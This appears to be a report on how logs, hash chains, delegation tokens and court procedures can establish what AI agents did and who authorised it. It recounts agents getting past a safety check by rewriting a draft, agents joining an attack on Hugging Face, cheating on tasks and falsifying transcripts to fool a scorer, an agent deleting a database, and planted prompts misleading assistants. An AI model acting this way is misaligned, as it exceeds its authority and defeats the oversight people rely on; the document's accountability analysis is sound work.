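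- every instruction the agent received, including the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and any customer message that might contain a planted command
- the exact version of the model and its settings, without which nobody can rerun the task
- each tool call, meaning each command the agent sent to another program, with details such as the amount and recipient of a refund
- the result of each call, including errors and refusals
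- each approval, with the person's name, what the screen showed them and how long they took

Recorded instructions mainly help to prove intent, recorded approvals help to prove authorisation, and records of errors in earlier runs help to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Small omissions can weaken this evidence. For example, if the log records that the agent paid a refund but not how much, nobody can tell from it whether the agent kept to a £50 limit.

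*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can use it to assign responsibility.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What common systems omit |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The details of a command and the data it returned |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Retries, approvals and handovers between agents |
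| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | Fields that a rule depends on, such as a prior approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Whoever started the task, when another agent carried it out |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Protection against later edits, which only two of the approaches surveyed provide |

In their example, an agent emails customer information to someone who should not have it. The log shows the database query and the email. It leaves out that a safety check blocked the agent's first draft, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person then approved the new version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way to get around the check, or know that a person approved it.

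Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a fact the log doesn't record, no one can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many entries it contains.

They support their argument with measurements from three tools. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them rated critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security flaws, not missing logs, so they are only indirect evidence that the records would be poor.

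The second tool checks each command before it runs and writes a signed log entry. It blocked all 48 attacks prepared for the test and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless commands. Over 1,000 commands, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per command, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. A company would therefore struggle to argue that good logging makes its agents too slow, although the measurements don't cover the cost of storing the logs or protecting the personal information in them.

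The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so an investigator can later work out which agent wrote what. It assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent in ordinary conditions. When the researchers stripped out every agent's identity, it was right only 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. It works only if somebody installed it before anything went wrong.

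### What a hash chain can prove

Whoever stores a log can usually edit it, so some systems link the entries in a hash chain. A program gives each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that it calculates from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

Suppose the retailer's agent pays refunds of £20, £400 and £35. Each entry gets a toy fingerprint, calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the refund, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so its calculation starts from 0.

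| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | After a change from £400 to £40 | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 20 | £20 | 20 |
| 2 | £400 | 3 × 20 + 400 = 460, remainder 72 | £40 | 3 × 20 + 40 = 100, remainder 3 |
| 3 | £35 | 3 × 72 + 35 = 251, remainder 57 | £35 | 3 × 3 + 35 = 44, remainder 44 |

If somebody edits the second entry without changing the fingerprints, the stored 72 no longer matches. They could also recalculate the rest of the chain, but the last fingerprint would then be 44, and anyone outside the company who had kept a copy of the original 57 would notice. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

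Fingerprints can't reveal an error made when the software first wrote the log. Suppose the agent refunds £400 but the software records £40. The fingerprints are 20, 3 and 44, and they fit. If the software leaves the refund out, the log has two entries with fingerprints 20 and 95, which also fit. A digital signature doesn't solve the problem, because it shows who sealed the log, not whether its contents are true.

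In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They made the harness write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half of them and adding an invented sentence in the other half. The harness's hash chain still verified all 28 logs.

Logs can also lose material without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected replies in which a model sent several commands at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered logs from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

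Careful reading is a poor safeguard against altered logs. Dai and colleagues tested whether AI models and people could detect a change made in one place in a log. The model that best distinguished altered logs from clean ones detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean logs. Human annotators, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. A forensic specialist might do better, but the changes were made to look natural and left little to find.

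The researchers got much better results by keeping a second log outside the harness. By comparing the two logs automatically, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

The paper's title borrows loosely from the law. American hearsay rules cover statements by people, so an automatic log more often raises questions of authenticity and reliability. Courts also often admit a company's routine business records unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. A jury may therefore see a log that only the company's own software wrote, and the claimant's lawyer would have to explain why it could be incomplete.

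### Independent evidence

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to companies' promises about their agents. In an invented case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its written policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm. An auditor checks the emails for March against the agent's own log, the approvals recorded on a separate server, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email passes through.

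| Email | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's log, the approval server and the gateway agree on the recipient and attachment | Complied |
| 2 | The agent's chat window recorded a click on "confirm", but the complete server log has no approval | Broke the policy |
| 3 | The agent's log names no approval, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
| 4 | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has no entry for it | Undecidable, because a person might have used the account |

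Zhao draws three conditions from cases like this. First, an independent record must cover every relevant action. Second, approvals must also have independent evidence and be tied to the details that matter, which here are the recipient and the attachment. Third, an auditor must check separately that a log is complete, because a valid signature protects only the entries it contains.

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so nobody can prove from it alone that the firm kept its promise.

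Someone suing the firm can disprove a claim about "every" email with one proven breach, so they need only the second email. Proving the claim would require evidence about all the emails. Disproving the claim doesn't help them prove intent, because even a perfect approval record can't show what the approver understood.

A company that neither built nor ran the agent often has the best independent record of what the agent did. For example, Railway's system received the command that deleted PocketOS's database, so PocketOS did not have to rely on the agent's account of what it had sent.

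### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free access to its models and could remove confidential information from the report.

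The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had instructions to break into a test program through one specified weakness, with a warning that other methods would fail. Breaking in through the specified weakness was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

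That belief helps to explain the attack. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the analysis identified these motives, which overlap:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or transcripts. The transcripts therefore corrected an important part of earlier press reports, which had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The figures are rough because METR did not have time to inspect the classifications closely.

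METR also found that agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The ones it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words and word fragments), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an act was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident it could detect lies. If a claimant relied on this analysis in court, OpenAI's lawyers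 would ask which findings a person had checked.

METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant message-board activity. METR could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut the model down and encrypted it. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. As a result, although the report covers the agents in detail, it contains very little about what any OpenAI employee knew.

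One gap in the records matters particularly to LASST, the non-profit that has to prove knowledge in its case against OpenAI. On 6 July, after discovering that agents had compromised an internal tool, OpenAI replaced the tool with a fresh copy. This was a sensible security repair, but it erased the messages agents had left on the earlier board. Those messages might have shown how much staff could have noticed before they restarted the tests the next day.

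### What can show why a system acted

In American federal courts, an expert who explains an agent's behaviour must use a reliable method, and judges often consider the method's error rate. Methods for explaining agents differ greatly in this respect.

#### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, but it can omit what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models are old, and a long cyberattack requires more working out than a multiple-choice question, so the omission rate may be lower for agents. But a court should not conclude that something played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention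 it.

Reasoning text is better evidence of how the agent interpreted its instructions. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The statement supports OpenAI's position that it never authorised the attack, and makes it hard to argue that the instructions were unclear. The statement doesn't show that any employee knew what the agent was about to do.

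#### Running the task again

Reruns can check a manager's claim to have been surprised. In a negligence case, they also show roughly what the developer or deployer would have found by testing.

A small number of reruns can easily miss a rare failure. If 200 runs produce no deletion, the investigators can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.5%. A company with thousands of runs a week might still see a deletion every few days. The files and web pages the agent relied on may also have changed since the accident.

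#### Comparing altered runs

Investigators can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose they run the retailer's task 200 times with the words "by Friday" and 200 times without them. The agent deletes messages in 30 of the runs with the deadline and four of those without it. The deadline then accounts for the deletions in about 26 of those 30 runs, or 87%.

Courts ask a similar question about causation, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. In cases about toxic chemicals, some American courts accept a doubling of risk as enough to prove causation, and here the risk is more than seven times as high. The comparison is therefore the most useful of these methods for proving that an instruction or a missing safeguard caused the harm. But it shows only the effect of the manager's words, and she may have had no idea that a deadline would matter.

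The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to extend this method to training by removing parts of a model's training data and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. This could show whether the developer had rewarded the behaviour, which would be strong evidence in a negligence case. But retraining a large model is expensive, and only the developer has the data.

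#### Finding the step that failed

Researchers have built benchmarks for "failure attribution", in which a program reads the transcript of a failed task and identifies the earliest mistake that caused the failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a widely used set of 184 failed runs, each with the decisive step marked. When the set was published in 2025, the best method identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

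Results have improved since then. *FALAT* (2026) presents a method that traces how each step depends on earlier ones. The method found the right step in 46.0% of runs by automatically designed groups of agents and 29.1% of runs by groups that people designed. It found the right agent in 68.0% and 73.0% of those runs, respectively. Without the method, Claude Sonnet 4 found the right step in 38.8% and 18.9%.

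Even the best of these step-level results is below 50%, so the chosen step is more likely to be wrong than right and would not, on its own, meet even the civil standard of proof. It could still help a human expert decide where to start reading. The models in *Hearsay* correctly named the fault in 74–91% of runs, but those were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and naming a fault is easier than finding the exact step that introduced it.

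*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that marking the decisive step takes expertise and is often ambiguous. Methods for finding that step also cover only the agents' run. In the PocketOS case, they might pick the agent's use of the token it had found, but somebody had left that token in the file long before the run began. The law can treat both acts as causes.

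#### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity consists of very large sets of numbers, which researchers are learning to interpret. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fed transcripts of failed tasks to a model and examined its internal activity at each step. The activity differed only slightly between the steps that had caused a failure and the others, so they trained another system to bring out the difference. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) examines whether models that identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure may still encode the right answer internally. Both papers study a model reading about a failure, so more accurate methods of this kind would help investigators find the mistake but would not provide direct evidence of what happened inside the agent that made it.

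Other researchers do study the model that acted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. The team said its tracing technique gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

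An expert could use such a result to challenge an agent's stated explanation, but would find it much harder to persuade a judge that the technique reveals the true reason for a decision made halfway through a two-day run. The expert would also need access to the model's weights, which the developer of a hosted model will not readily give to an opponent.

### Who holds the records

The developer, the deployer and outside services such as Railway may each hold part of the record, while the person harmed usually has none of it.

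If someone runs an agent on a private machine with downloaded weights, that person may hold all the records of what it did. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people should have a complete and verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang built a system that records each action in a Merkle tree, a branching arrangement of hashes. In a log of 10,000 entries, a proof that a particular entry is present takes only 448 bytes.

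This would help an honest user show what happened, but the system doesn't protect the log against someone with full control of the machine. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, could have stopped the recording or rebuilt the log before showing it to anyone.

#### Log duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires developers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A regulation of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

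An ordinary coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably not count as high-risk. Zhao also objects that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. A developer could comply and still have only a log that its own software wrote.

Six months is short compared with the time people have to sue, which is six years for most negligence claimants in England. A job applicant rejected by software may not suspect discrimination until the logs are gone. Regulators can ask developers for logs under the Act, but Articles 12, 19 and 26 give the applicant no right to see them. Separate EU rules on product liability let courts order some disclosure.

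#### Getting records through the courts

In an American civil case, each side must hand over relevant records the other requests, and a subpoena can compel outsiders such as a hosting company to produce theirs. A judge can refuse a request that would cost too much for what is at stake, or restrict who sees trade secrets. English courts can also order a company innocently caught up in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer, which could help someone in Shambaugh's position if the company knows who the operator is.

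Courts have already ordered AI companies to keep and produce records on a large scale. In May 2025, in copyright cases brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds because the conversations belonged to people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Agent logs raise the same concern, since they may contain customers' emails and medical or financial records.

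Companies have to preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a company that automatically deletes its logs every 30 days may lose them before then without breaking any rule. Even if the company should have kept them, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the lost logs were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. This gives a company little reason to keep logs that might be used against it. A victim's lawyer should therefore write as soon as possible to every company that may hold records, asking it to preserve them.

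### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and the family of Benavides needed the car's crash data to show what Autopilot had done. Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla said it did not have the data. The family's lawyers had a chip from the damaged car and hired a hacker known as greentheonly to read a copy of its contents. Within minutes, he found the missing data, which was marked for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash, according to a passage by the same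 reporters quoted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025). Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers all along, but denied hiding it deliberately.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was to pay $42.6 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, and that Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside.

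Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million. The US business lobby also filed a brief supporting Tesla that day, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling.

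The dispute over the data shows how much depended on the lawyers having part of the car, though it does not prove that Autopilot was defective. The chip contained a second copy of the evidence, outside Tesla's control. A person harmed by an agent on a company's servers has no wreckage to examine, so they may have to accept the company's statement that it has no records.

### Proposals to preserve evidence

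Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry, the data a running system sends back to its operator (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

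Keeping the weights would let investigators rerun a task on the model that caused the harm, even after the developer had replaced it. But METR's difficulty at OpenAI was getting access, and even the company's own researchers could not use the encrypted model. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A developer could reasonably ask for strict security before letting outsiders run a model that had just attacked another company.

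The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. It would apply to OpenAI, but not to a small company that gives an agent access to its customers' records and deletes the logs after a month.

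## Records of who delegated authority to whom

A company can keep complete, tamper-evident logs and still be unable to show who authorised a particular act. Suppose five people on the online retailer's support team share one AI agent, which pays refunds through its own account. The log shows that the account paid a customer £400 at 10:14 with a valid credential, but not which of the five asked for the refund or whether that person had the power to approve one.

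A trainee who isn't authorised to approve refunds could ask an AI agent to issue one, and the payment would go through because the agent's account has that authority. Computer scientists have called this the confused deputy problem since 1988. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. They recommend checking its authority each time it calls a tool, because a check at login can't cover requests that haven't been made yet.

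### Identity, delegation and scope

To connect an act to a person, a record needs three facts:

- **Identity:** which agent acted.
- **Delegation:** for whom it acted.
- **Scope:** within what limits, such as what it could buy, how much it could spend and until when.

A signed token can carry all three. The person granting the authority signs the token with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The much cruder token in the PocketOS case worked for whoever held it and did not limit them to the web domains it was meant for.

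Many agents log in as their user, so the website's records show only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name the user in one field and the agent in another. A shop's record would then show that customer 4471 bought a ticket through booking agent 9, which matters if the customer later says she never used the website.

When one agent passes work to another, somebody has to decide what authority goes with it. Tallam (2026) asks in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* whether the second agent should have the first agent's authority, its own, or neither. The safest rule is to allow only what both agents may do. An agent with access to every customer file would then get only the one it needs for the task, and an agent barred from making payments could not gain that power by accepting a job.

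### A $200 travel budget

Suppose a traveller tells her AI assistant to arrange a trip and lets it spend up to $200. The assistant passes the train booking to a specialised agent, which asks a payment service to pay the rail company.

| Step | Who signs | Who receives it | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The traveller | Her assistant | Travel only, $200 in total, until Friday at 6 pm |
| 2 | The assistant | The booking agent | One return train ticket for 12 June, up to $150, until 3 pm today |
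| 3 | The booking agent | The payment service | Pay the rail company $138 once, within five minutes |

Before paying, the payment service checks the signature at each step and confirms that each signer is the party that received the previous token. It then checks that each limit falls within the previous one. Here $138 is less than $150, which is less than $200, and a train ticket counts as travel. If text hidden on a web page tricked the assistant into signing a $500 token, the payment service would refuse it, because the traveller had authorised only $200.

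Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call the progressive narrowing of authority as it is delegated "attenuation". *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, requires attenuation at every step. The extension also requires services to check the whole delegation chain and lets them limit its length.

Narrowing each token does not limit total spending. The assistant could give two booking agents $150 each, and both chains would pass the checks although together they allow $300. The payment service can prevent this by keeping a running total of spending against the traveller's original token, so that $62 would remain after the train ticket. If the two agents use different payment services, neither service has the other's total, so the assistant has to divide the budget in advance. Tallam describes a similar problem with information,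 where an agent is allowed to read each of two datasets but combining them reveals something that neither contains.

#### Cancelling the authority

At noon the traveller changes her mind. The assistant and the booking agent already hold their tokens, and the signatures are still valid. Her cancellation must cover both tokens, and it works only if the payment service checks for it before paying. If she cancels only the train booking, the assistant should keep the rest of its authority.

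Many systems rely on tokens that expire quickly. Tallam reports a 2026 proof by Parakhin that this works badly for fast AI agents, because the number of unauthorised acts grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. An agent making ten calls a second with a five-minute token could make 3,000 calls after its user had cancelled its authority. If the agent had to renew its authority after every five calls, it could make at most five, however fast it ran. In Parakhin's comparison, this reduced unauthorised operations 120-fold.

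Cancellation can't undo a payment. If the booking agent bought the ticket at 11:58, the traveller needs a refund, and whether she gets one depends on the rail company's terms.

#### What the final record proves

The three signed steps prove that somebody with the traveller's key approved up to $200 of travel, that the assistant passed on part of that authority, and that the payment stayed within it. This is good evidence of actual authority, and a rail company that can check the steps has less need to rely on apparent authority.

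The record can also help locate a mistake. If the ticket is for 21 June, the second token shows whether the assistant passed on the wrong date or the booking agent ignored the right one. It doesn't show that the traveller wanted that train or would have accepted its price, or even that she was the person using her key.

### Why ordinary logs can't recover a delegation

If nobody records a delegation when an agent acts, investigators may be unable to work out later who delegated authority to whom. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove this for logs and causal traces, the records that companies usually keep. A causal trace links each event to the one that triggered it, such as a database query to the search that caused it.

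The proof assumes at least two events and two delegations, and that neither the log nor the trace shows which event belongs to which delegation. In the smallest example, with two events, Ana and Ben each give a task to the same agent, which works under its own account.

| What the log records | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, the agent reads the salary file | Ana's task | Ben's task |
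| 10:03, the agent posts a message to all staff | Ben's task | Ana's task |

The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from it whose task led the agent to open the salary file.

The general argument works in the same way. Let *E* be the events, *R* the causal links between them, *a* their recorded details and *D* the true assignment of events to delegations. Ordinary recording is a function *F* that leaves out *D*:

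*F*(*E*, *R*, *a*, *D*) = (*E*, *R*, *a*)

Any other assignment *D′* produces the same output, so nobody can work backwards from the output to *D*. (A six-event illustration in the paper fails, because both of its groupings put the same three events together, but the proof does not depend on it.)

Like Nian and colleagues' proof about facts missing from a log, this result is close to a truism. It also applies only to the log and the trace. Other evidence could help, since Ana's messages to the agent might mention salaries, or Ben might have been on holiday. The result matters most when a company's agents run hundreds of overlapping tasks and an investigator can't interview everyone.

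A causal trace doesn't help much in establishing who delegated authority to whom, although it looks like a record of who started an action. The traveller's assistant might search for trains and hotels in two unconnected traces under one delegation. A single trace can also cross from one delegation to another when an agent hands over part of its work. Session numbers have similar weaknesses, because a retry may start a new session and a sub-agent may run on a different system.

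Mishra and Sharad simulated three kinds of work, with 3,000 runs of each, to measure how badly the usual methods fail. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of the events in a delegation when an agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it made many retries. The median was 100% for work shared among several agents, but only because each delegation in that simulation happened to leave one connected trace.

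A stronger method that combined traces, sessions and timing recovered every event in the median delegation in all three kinds of work. But this measure doesn't penalise a method for including events from somebody else's delegation. A method that grouped together everything Ana and Ben's shared agent did would score perfectly, even though it would make each of them appear responsible for the other's task.

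#### Recording the delegation at the time

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools. It gives each delegation an identifier tied to an authenticated person or service, and attaches that identifier to every tool call made under that delegation. When an agent creates another agent, the gateway records the source of the new agent's authority. If a call arrives with no delegation, the gateway marks it as unknown.

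The gateway assigns every event it handles to the right delegation, but this follows from its design and is not an experimental finding. The researchers measured the gateway's overhead in a small test that produced about 70,000 events. The average record grew from 341 to 588 bytes, and the added delay was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. They expect more overhead in large systems. Questions that had taken an analyst 6–14 search operations took 1–3.

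The gateway doesn't record anything an agent does through another route. Its records also don't show whether the person wanted the act. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales figures, then a table of employees' pay, and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. The gateway would correctly record all of this under the user's delegation, because the agent was working on her task, but a court would still have to decide whether her request authorised any use of the pay table. The record would look the same if a planted instruction had caused the leak.

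### Tokens, payment mandates and agent identifiers

Most proposals build on OAuth, the standard that lets an app use part of someone's account without learning the password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that one app is dealing with one service. Neither is true of an agent working overnight through three other agents. Companies often deal with this by letting the agent reuse its user's token or giving it a permanent key with broad powers, but both make it harder to tell who did what.

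Engineers have dealt with parts of the problem. One extension lets an agent exchange its user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent. Another lets the agent request permission, which the user can grant on a separate device, such as a phone. But *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely deployed token format carried a chain of delegations that a service could verify.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and comes from an existing login provider. The second identifies the agent and can include its documentation and known limitations. The user signs the third, which authorises that agent to act for her, lists its powers, and states when they expire or how to check whether she has cancelled them. A website would accept the agent only if the third token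 matched the other two. The scheme is more practical than one built from nothing because it reuses login systems that companies already have.

Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed after it is issued, while an agent's task keeps changing. They propose keeping a live map of who has delegated what to whom and checking every request against it. A delegation could then depend on current conditions, for example applying only on secure hardware or only while an employee is on the company network. However, every service would depend on the map's operator, who would see much of what everyone's agents were doing.

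#### Google's payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 with more than 60 payment and technology companies. As announced, AP2 uses signed documents called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which lists the exact items and the price. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. A payment mandate shows the card company that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

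In a dispute, a cart mandate would be much better evidence than an intent mandate, because it shows that the buyer approved that particular purchase. An intent mandate proves what limits the buyer set, but the parties could still dispute whether the buyer intended the purchase.

A signed limit would have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship in Davos. If his mandate had capped spending at 500 francs and the organisers had seen it, they could hardly have believed that the agent had authority for the deal. But the agent agreed to the deal during negotiations, before any payment, so a system that checks only payments would have applied the limit too late.

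#### Identifying the agent

A website may want to know which agent is visiting even when no money is involved. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a site can check that they come from OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't show which customer sent the agent or what that customer allowed. An identifier is much more useful to a victim if some company can connect it to a person.

### Standards and bills in the United States

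The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency most likely to decide which of these designs government contractors adopt. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a proposed project about agents' identity and authorisation. PYMNTS reported that NIST also planned to hold listening sessions in April on obstacles to adopting AI before issuing any concrete guidance. One critic complained of "more RFIs [requests for information], more listening sessions, more convening". Two bills would set deadlines for NIST.

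#### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*). It is pending there, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is mainly meant to increase competition by making large online platforms admit AI agents that their users have chosen, instead of favouring the platforms' own. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, thinks independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

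The discussion draft that Warner's office published in June, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), contains most of the elements of a good delegation record:

- The user's authorisation must be "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable".
- The agent must keep real-time records of what it does and show them to the user on request.
- It may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the second agent then has the same duties.
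- NIST would have 180 days to identify or develop standards for delegation credentials, for checking an agent's identity, and for cancelling its authority in real time.

The draft's record-keeping rule exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects the user's privacy, but it would also let users erase the evidence after sending an agent to do something dishonest. The duty to show records is owed only to the user, so a person harmed by the agent would still have to get them through a court.

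Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. The firm's example is a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive room than the user expected. Even if every credential were valid, the user and the hotel could still disagree about who should pay. The bill also doesn't address agents that operate the user's own browser, as Perplexity's shopping assistant did on Amazon.

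#### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It addresses agents inside an organisation's network, which employees or suppliers may have installed without telling anyone. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Congressman Gottheimer's office, 2026), NIST would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, and revoking its access at any time.

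Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that NIST would have a year to produce the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. A claimant in a negligence case could cite even voluntary standards as evidence of what a reasonable company does.

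Axios also notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. Any that have not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Approving without understanding

A signature, like a recorded click on "approve", doesn't show that the person understood the consequences. A manager might sign a token that lets an agent "manage the storage account" without realising that this includes deleting every backup. Software designers can make the signature better evidence of understanding by showing the consequence before the manager signs, such as "this agent will be able to delete every backup".

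People also approve too readily when requests keep coming. In 2022 an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor refused the first requests but eventually accepted one. The record of that approval was genuine, but it was not evidence that the contractor wanted to let the attacker in.

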